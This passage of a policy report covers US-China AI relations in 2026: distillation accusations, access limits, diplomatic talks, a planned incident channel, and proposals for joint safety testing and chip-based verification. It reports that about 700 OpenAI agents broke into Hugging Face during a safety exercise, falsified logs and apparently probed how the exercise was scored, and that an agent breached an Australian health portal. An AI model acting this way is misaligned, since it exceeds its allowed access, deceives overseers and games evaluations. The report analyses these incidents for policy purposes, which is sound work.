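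China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a common and neutral technique and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to questions, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

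The ministry's point about common practice has some support. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. His admission does not address the charge that Chinese companies hid their identity to get around restrictions. The fuller statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* criticises the restrictions, calling the geographic limits in American user agreements overly broad and unfair.

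Distillation matters to safety because a copied model may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. If a developer collects only answers about programming and mathematics, the new model's training data contains none of the original's refusals of dangerous requests. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation could strip away guardrails, but the ones he mentioned keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The loss of safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks is a more serious concern for other countries, including China.

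Measures against distillation could also interfere with safety testing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs the agencies want companies to look for, such as use around the clock and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. An automated safety test can look the same. The agencies also advise companies to give suspected distillers altered answers, or answers from a weaker model, without telling them. A Chinese institute that tested an American model through an ordinary account might unknowingly publish a false result. A company could avoid the problem by registering approved testers and giving them normal answers.

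### Limits on who may use a model

In June 2026, a suspension cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. A limit based on nationality rather than location could exclude a Chinese citizen who works on AI safety in California or a tester at the British institute, as well as a company in Beijing.

The US and Chinese governments are each considering further limits, this time on Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US government was exploring whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to the country's most capable models, but neither plan was final.

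Supporters of American limits fear dependence on Chinese technology as well as security flaws. A report that The Washington Times (2026) quoted in June warned that Chinese AI was spreading through open-weight release and aggressive pricing. It also claimed that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the same figure in September 2025, after testing whether attackers could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The figure therefore measures how easily outsiders can take over an agent, not how willing the agent is to help a criminal user. The models tested are more than a year old.

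Foreign researchers can study such weaknesses because they can download the models and run them on their own computers. If Beijing blocked foreign downloads of China's best models, these researchers would lose the easiest way to test them, and joint testing would depend on Chinese permission. The block could also reduce misuse, because people cannot remove the safeguards from a model they cannot download. China could preserve some outside checks by letting selected foreign institutes test the models under supervision. An American limit on commercial use would do less damage to research if it exempted testing.

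### Does an American lead make safety affordable?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in an essay on 12 September 2026. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the US and the world", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two positions are compatible if a lead gives a developer time for safety work. A developer six months ahead of its closest rival can do three months of extra testing and still be ahead. On this argument, chip controls and measures against distillation help safety by giving American developers that time.

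The argument fails if the restrictions do not preserve a lead. Chinese models are close behind the best American ones despite four years of chip controls, and Asia Times (2026) suggests that the controls pushed Chinese companies toward distillation. But Chinese models might be much closer if China had unlimited chips. The agencies' account of distillation, if accurate, suggests that Chinese developers depend on American models for some of their progress. Bessent claims that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". Even if he is right, a lead of a few weeks would leave little time for testing.

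American developers would also have to use the time for safety work. In July 2026, when the United States was still ahead, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so its lead did not guarantee adequate precautions. Trump said the same month that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". A government that sees AI this way has little reason to encourage its companies to slow down. Amodei's company also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors, although this does not make his argument wrong.

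Some Chinese commentators see American safety proposals as a form of containment. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued before the September talks that Washington wanted global AI rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He expected the talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses" and no easing of export controls. He also predicted that the containment policy would become more obvious after the US midterm elections.

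The November rule followed those elections and so fits his prediction, though other events may explain its timing better. BAAI's listing lends some support to the broader charge, because it shows that Washington will restrict an institution that foreign safety researchers regard as a partner. George Chen of The Asia Group told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem in their AI competition.

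The United States imposed the chip controls a year before the Bletchley summit and justified them on military grounds, so safety was not the original pretext. Many safety proposals would also bind American companies. Chinese scientists helped to write the Beijing red lines, which apply to every developer. An incident channel does not require China to give up any technology. The Chinese government seems to distinguish between safety and containment, since its Commerce Ministry repeated its willingness to hold talks on AI in the same statement in which it accused Washington of seeking a monopoly.

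Chinese commentators also say controls will only make China more self-sufficient. This is hard to test, because Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022. If the commentators are right, the controls could eventually make a safety agreement harder to check, because foreign governments estimate China's computing power partly from the chips it buys abroad and would know less about chips it made itself.

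## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to the 2026 incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when chip controls were already an obstacle. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until September 2026, when they also agreed to set up an incident channel.

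### Why Geneva disappointed the Americans

Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Officials from China's science and industry ministries and its Cyberspace Administration also attended, but Beijing had put in charge a diplomat who managed relations with the United States.

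Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes and were quickly disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the idea of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought China's leaders cared less about AGI than about using AI throughout the economy, so warnings about loss of control seemed abstract to them. An American offer to accept the same limits might reduce the suspicion, but it would not persuade officials who thought the danger was remote.

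Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI as it claimed. He says China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because its leaders chose a different goal. The newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and wins concessions. Washington later regretted some earlier agreements with China, including those on trade and cybersecurity. Americans who expect this pattern may assume that Chinese officials who play down AGI are bargaining.

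The officials named in the article are all American, and no Chinese participant is known to have published a comparable account. The governments' 2024 statements support part of the story, since Beijing objected in its statement to American restrictions on Chinese AI. But the White House also complained about the misuse of AI by China and others. Both delegations therefore brought grievances as well as safety concerns to the talks, which took place six months before an election that could replace the American side.

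### What the 2024 nuclear agreement covers

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, describes the agreement this way, as the White House did at the time. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

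Command and control includes the satellites and radars that detect a launch, the software that interprets their data, the attack plans a leader can choose from, and the network that transmits the order. The agreement covers only the leader's choice, so both countries can use AI at every other stage, the weakness Qi Haotian pointed out.

Biden and Xi did not define human control. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, so the agreement required nothing new of it. Sullivan values it mainly as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". He says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they favoured a more laissez-faire approach and did not seem interested.

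### How Claude Mythos brought Washington back

The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that its developer, Anthropic, restricted access to it. People in government and industry feared it could get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided its form.

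The change was sudden. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. He explained that most of them saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

Mythos seems to have changed more minds in Washington than in Beijing, where experts had asked for talks before the model appeared. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to be revived, according to Concordia AI. Chinese reactions to Mythos were mixed. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a well-connected think tank, cited the model as an example of growing risk, but Remler says it impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" because they doubted they could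 catch up. Chinese officials may therefore have wanted talks partly to learn about American progress or to slow it down.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The Chinese foreign ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they could begin in four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

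Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, during trade talks in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes their teams' exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

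By then the American agenda had grown. In May Bessent had spoken of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. In July agents built by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. After the September meeting Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, and he listed rogue AI agents as well as non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), a Hong Kong report. Washington was now raising much the same danger that Chinese officials had called academic in Geneva, and it had the July break-in as an example.

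He Lifeng is also far more senior than Yang Tao, so he can make ministries cooperate. But he and Bessent are economic officials, and the AI talks are part of the same process as the trade talks. That gives the two governments regular occasions to discuss AI, but also means a dispute over tariffs or chips could delay a conversation about a dangerous model.

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting. The channel was therefore mainly the work of Bessent, He and their teams. According to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, Trump publicly signalled that he didn't want to slow AI development, while Xi said the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to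 keep the technology under human control.

The two governments' accounts of their three summits in 2026 differ as follows:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Talks on "AI protocols" will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue |
| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" will cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel will handle "SI incidents"; the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" will cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel will handle "AI incidents" |
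| Shenzhen, 19 November | The leaders will set up "joint guardrails" and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) includes both September accounts, which differ little except in the name. The accounts after Shenzhen differed over what the leaders had agreed.

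### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

Bessent set out American aims for the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 10 November, at a New York dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he hoped to set up a channel for warnings and to exchange standards for testing large models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* adds that he expected the two countries to share best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relationship and to manage their differences.

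Six days later, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and it may express the journal's view rather than a new policy. Even so, its attitude is very different from the one Americans described in Geneva.

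On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". The two positions are compatible because an arrangement between two governments is not a global rule. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

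Bessent's claim about military decisions, made on CNBC on 20 November, is more specific but still ambiguous. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions". He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself, which is a very different limit. Some warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Only the first limit would seem to forbid this. Centrum.cz raises a similar question about whether a commander would have to approve each strike in an attack or only the operation as a whole.

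China has not publicly confirmed either version, so the military agreement remains an American claim about a private conversation. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limit on military systems. Xi may have agreed to more than his ministry published. Or he may have repeated his usual position on human control, and Bessent, who had gone to Shenzhen with "human judgment" on his list of aims, may have applied it to the armed forces.

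Even a confirmed promise would be hard to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in the decision without really making it. Few concrete scenarios exist for how AI errors could start or prolong a war, so Liao wants experts to develop them.

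The leaders also missed an opportunity to bring Russia into the 2024 nuclear agreement. Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen, and the three agreed to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. The other two leaders are not known to have asked Russia to accept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Did the November round take place?

The White House had promised another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether one took place. The Korea Times assumed in September that the promise referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, so the White House could say it had kept its promise. But five days after that meeting, the caption to an opinion article in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the next dialogue as due in November.

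United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says the two sides had confirmed a separate round for 27 November. It is the only known source for that date, and some of its other details don't match the official texts. For example, it says the governments agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, although both had said November. No known announcement or news report confirms that the round took place.

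The same senior officials were handling two disputes on a crowded timetable. They were still arguing over the new American chip rules. China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later that month.

As of late November, the leaders' next scheduled chance to talk was the December G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. A bilateral announcement therefore seemed more likely than an AI agreement among all the G20 countries.

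### How a warning would travel

Nobody has published rules for the incident channel. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and employ technical staff to make that judgement. The table shows how a warning would pass through these steps.

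| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects an incident | Companies' own monitoring | A shared standard for monitoring AI agents and keeping records |
| The company tells its government | A Californian law on AI incidents; Chinese rules on cyber incidents | A national duty in either country that is specific to AI |
| Officials judge how serious it is | Nothing published | A definition of "incident", a threshold and an agency to apply it |
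| They notify the other government | The agreement to set up a channel | Named contacts, a deadline and a list of what a warning must contain |
| The other government responds | Nothing published | Rules on follow-up questions and on keeping the information secret |

California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office since January 2026. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In China, network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours. That rule would probably apply more readily to a company attacked by an AI agent than to the company that built the agent.

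Bessent wants either government to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Incidents involving a country's own models are hard to track when the models have open weights. If a criminal in a third country misused a DeepSeek model, the company might never know, and Beijing could not warn anyone.

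Another problem is who would staff each end of the channel. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutions or new regulators could do it. The American institute has technical staff, but Beijing would probably have to use a ministry or one of CnAISDA's members.

Officials would also have to answer when the other side calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That refusal is a good reason for the "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues recommend, because officials who exchange routine reports every month know whom to call and are less likely to treat a call as an accusation.

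A Chinese proposal would make reporting stricter. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They said that time had been short in September and that both sides planned to take up specific problems in November. According to the account's list, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two governments would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one of them failed to report. Setting consequences for failing to report goes beyond anything Washington has publicly proposed. It would also be hard to enforce, because the other government might never learn of an unreported incident.

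### What should trigger a warning?

Triolo suggests a low threshold. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Officials would hear of problems early, but they might receive so many warnings about minor intrusions that they stopped paying attention.

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would produce far fewer warnings. It would also exclude near misses, such as an agent getting into a hospital's network without doing damage, which may be the cases engineers could learn most from.

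Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Both leaders should quickly hear of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Governments have different reasons to report accidents and attacks. A government can admit a laboratory accident without admitting hostile intent, and it can warn a rival about a terrorist group, but it will not report its own attack. If Washington believed Beijing was behind an attack, it would be more likely to use the channel to complain than to warn.

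These suggestions could be combined if the two governments agreed on a scale. Technical staff could include a minor intrusion in a regular report, a damaging one could require a call within hours, and a threat to nuclear systems could go straight to the leaders. Yuyuan Tantian has called for the two sides to classify and grade AI risks, and to agree on what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control, before they discuss more complicated rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports cooperation on incident reporting and early warning, provided that the exchange is reciprocal and "AI security" doesn't become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific contact.

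Grading would take time, however. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have made slow progress on their glossary, and officials would have to negotiate wording that commits their governments. Officials could start with a short list of examples that both sides agree should trigger a call and add the definitions later.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

The intrusion of July 2026 shows how these steps might work. Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and data from developers around the world, including many in China. From 11 to 13 July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the exercise was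 scored.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. An incident channel that relied on OpenAI to report the attack would have carried no warning for the first nine days. For the last four of those days, Chinese officials could have read about the attack in the news without knowing that OpenAI's agents were probably behind it.

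If the Californian law applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, but whether it applied is arguable. Under the law's definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and the falsified logs might qualify under that.

The three experts' rules would have led to different responses to the intrusion. Under Triolo's threshold, the United States should have warned China, because agents had gained unauthorised access to an American website. Under Chan's, it probably would not have had to, since there is no sign of physical harm or serious economic damage. Sisson would classify the intrusion as unexpected behaviour during research, to be handled in a call between technical staff, and nothing suggests that it was grave enough to involve the presidents.

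China had a good reason to want the warning, because its developers publish models on Hugging Face and would have needed to know whether the agents had altered any files. The United States had a reason to say little, because a full account would have revealed to a rival what unreleased American agents could do and how they had escaped their restrictions. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first warning could be limited to the time of the attack, the systems affected, the signs engineers should look for and whether the agents were still active.

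Suppose the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The agents' logs would be the obvious evidence, but in the actual incident the agents had falsified some of them. American officials would have needed independent records, for example from the company that supplied the computers, and Chinese officials would have had to trust those records.

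Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident and that laboratories can slow down whenever they like. This position might help in a crisis, because Washington could tell Beijing that a company had made a mistake and the government was making it stop. But Chinese officials might not believe that the American government was uninvolved in the actions of one of the country's most important AI companies. The claim would be more convincing if Washington could point to a law the company had broken.

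The channel would also not help other countries. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Because the portal was neither American nor Chinese, none of the rules that experts have suggested would clearly have required a warning to anyone, and Australia is not part of the channel. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a say in discussions of AI risk but does not propose adding them to the channel.

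### How much more is attainable?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

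Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for Trump to approve talks. If so, a strong new Chinese model could weaken American support for the dialogue just as the two countries' laboratories began to face the same dangers.

Others have suggested small next steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET wants the two governments to begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperation first because Washington may move slowly. California already collects incident reports that it could share, but a state cannot speak for the US government on national security.

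Legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's interest in exchanging test methods makes this a realistic subject. It would also address a weakness of any hotline, since officials can report an incident only after a developer's precautions have failed.

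## Proposals for joint safety research, verification and agreed limits

To prevent AI accidents rather than only report them, Chinese and foreign experts would have to work together earlier, on safety research, tests before release or limits on what anyone may build. Each of these requires sharing more information than a warning does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how much rivals would give away in different kinds of technical work. The team of 22 includes Yoshua Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so it probably favoured cooperation from the start. No member of the team lists a Chinese institution, and the dangers they discuss are mostly ones a Western government would raise.

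### What sharing research could cost

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, which makes it both better behaved and more useful. Cooperation can also help a rival catch up, for instance by giving it access to the other side's know-how or computers.

Some projects would reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers estimating whether a model could shut down a power grid, for instance, need to know the grid's weak points. A partner might also use a project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

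Bucknall and colleagues apply these four concerns to four areas of research:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if they only confirm known claims | Small, for the same reason | Chip designs and data-centre security | A backdoor for faking compliance |
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Very little | Very little | Few, if sensitive subjects are left out | Steering a standard to favour one's own companies |
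| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possible, because most tools have many uses | Possible, but both sides get the same tools | Details of national computer systems | Misuse of computing power; backdoors |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Little, though developers may chase high scores | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Many for weapons and cyberattacks, few for other subjects | Access to the models under test |

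"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" describes verification and protocols as "less-challenging" areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. It does not rank the areas within each pair, advise against the harder two, or compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. Cooperation in an area may be safe because it achieves little, so a government should not treat this classification as a list of priorities.

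### A shared protocol and a joint weapons test

Chinese and American institutes could agree on how to test whether a model can copy itself. Their protocol would specify which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, whether its safeguards are on and what counts as a working copy. Researchers already know how to run such tests, so sharing a protocol would reveal almost nothing, and neither side would need access to the other's models. The main risk is that each side would argue for a definition that suits its own companies. The benefit could be considerable, because Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory reached very different conclusions about self-replication, and a common protocol would show whether the difference came from the models or the tests.

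A joint test of whether models can help make biological weapons does much worse on the same criteria. The questions and marking scheme would show which steps government experts consider difficult. Testers would use special techniques to draw out a model's full abilities, and these can also improve a model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Some developers then built this into their models' standing instructions. A developer who wanted a model with dangerous skills could use the test to measure progress. If the institutes ran the test together on unreleased models, each would also have to let the other's staff near its systems.

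The institutes could reduce these risks by using a common protocol, writing separate, secret questions and exchanging only the results. But neither could then check that the other's questions were hard enough. Bucknall and colleagues would call this arrangement coordination, in which parties pursue a shared goal in parallel, rather than collaboration, in which they work together.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals begin with less secret subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, but this would be a poor starting point for China and the United States. Chinese developers must test their models for violations of "core socialist values", and the White House wants models to be "ideologically neutral", so the institutes could spend years arguing about what counts as bias. It would be better to start with models that copy themselves or agents that break into systems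 without permission, since these subjects are less secret than weapons and less political than bias.

### Topic lists and existing joint research

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists a broader range of subjects for cooperation, including safety techniques, preventing misuse, aligning AI with human values, helping societies adapt, infrastructure for AI agents, and verification and enforcement. Xiao Qian's June 2026 proposals on incidents and testing are more practical. A 2024 IAPS list, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, adds lessons from each country's AI regulation, a subject that carries little risk because most of the rules are public.

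Verification appears in Western papers and in the statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice. Incident reporting also has support on both sides. A channel for reporting incidents will need a common definition of an "AI incident", which Bucknall and colleagues class as a protocol, one of the areas where cooperation is easier.

Xiao and Treasury Secretary Bessent both recommend testing, while Bucknall and colleagues place it in the harder group. This conflict may be smaller than it seems, because Bessent has spoken of exchanging standards for tests, which is closer to writing a protocol than to testing a model together. The lists disagree more seriously over research on safety techniques. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it first on their list, but a better way of making models follow instructions would also improve a rival's products.

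Chinese and American researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the foreign country whose researchers most often co-author papers with Americans, according to Bucknall and colleagues' analysis of data up to 2022. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. The data predate the Entity List decisions on Zhipu and BAAI and the NeurIPS boycott, so they may overstate how much the two countries' researchers work together now.

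*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* is a long, jointly written review of alignment research, led from Peking University. Its co-authors include Gao Wen, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and researchers at American universities. A review of published work fits the criteria well because it contains no secrets.

Commercial cooperation can spread the benefits of research in ways nobody planned, which an American official could cite as a success or a warning. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers around the world adopted it.

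### What can be checked, and what each check reveals

A promise to limit AI does little good if a government can break it unnoticed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Most proposals therefore begin with AI chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

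The amount of computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time they run. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about 29 days to do 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. The same chips could instead spend that month answering customers' questions. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company owns can therefore calculate the largest model it could have trained, but can't tell whether it trained one.

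| Check | What it can establish | What it reveals to a rival | What doesn't work yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and spot checks of shipments | Roughly how many chips a country has | Who is buying chips and where they go | Finding smuggled chips or secret domestic production |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Types of hardware, their weaknesses and security systems | Showing what the chips have been calculating |
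| Monitoring devices on or beside chips | How much computation a job used | Possibly details of the chip's design | Reliable protection against tampering |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether a model came from the declared data and process | The data and model, unless a trusted third party does the work | Use on the largest models |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do under test conditions | The model's abilities and the testers' methods | Proving that a model lacks an ability |

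Governments have previously agreed to limit what inspectors can learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to take photographs, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft or supply its own. A data centre equivalent would be a device that counts operations but cannot read the data. Bucknall and colleagues describe proposals for such devices that would not require details of the chip's design.

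Both countries would have to trust the device, which may be harder than building it. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Chinese officials would suspect that a monitoring feature could also spy on users or switch the chip off. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese device in an American data centre.

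Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that any backdoor is more likely to be found. Open development would also make it easier to include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), because American export rules exempt published software.

Repeating part of a training run would be a stronger check than counting operations. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data it used between them. An inspector would pick an interval, repeat the training and check that the result matched the next copy. The inspector would need the model and the data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in principle keep both secret, but researchers have used them only on the training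 of much smaller models.

The most ambitious idea is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will always meet a specification. Engineers have used it on software for decades, but existing methods cannot handle language models or agents that interact freely with people. A treaty that required such proof would in practice ban these systems.

Chip-based checks will also become less useful if developers learn to train powerful models with less computation or to spread training over many small sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect both to make monitoring harder over time, though they think frontier models may still need large clusters. An agreement would therefore have to lower its computing limits as methods improved, and inspectors would need to know about improvements that companies keep secret.

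Trials of verification methods could begin before either government agrees to limit anything. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking a limit on the size of explosions, and the exercise helped arms control talks. Chinese and American engineers could similarly run a harmless, published training job in one data centre and check whether the other side's device recorded it correctly.

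### Proposals to limit or slow development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the seven researchers who wrote the paper work at the institute.

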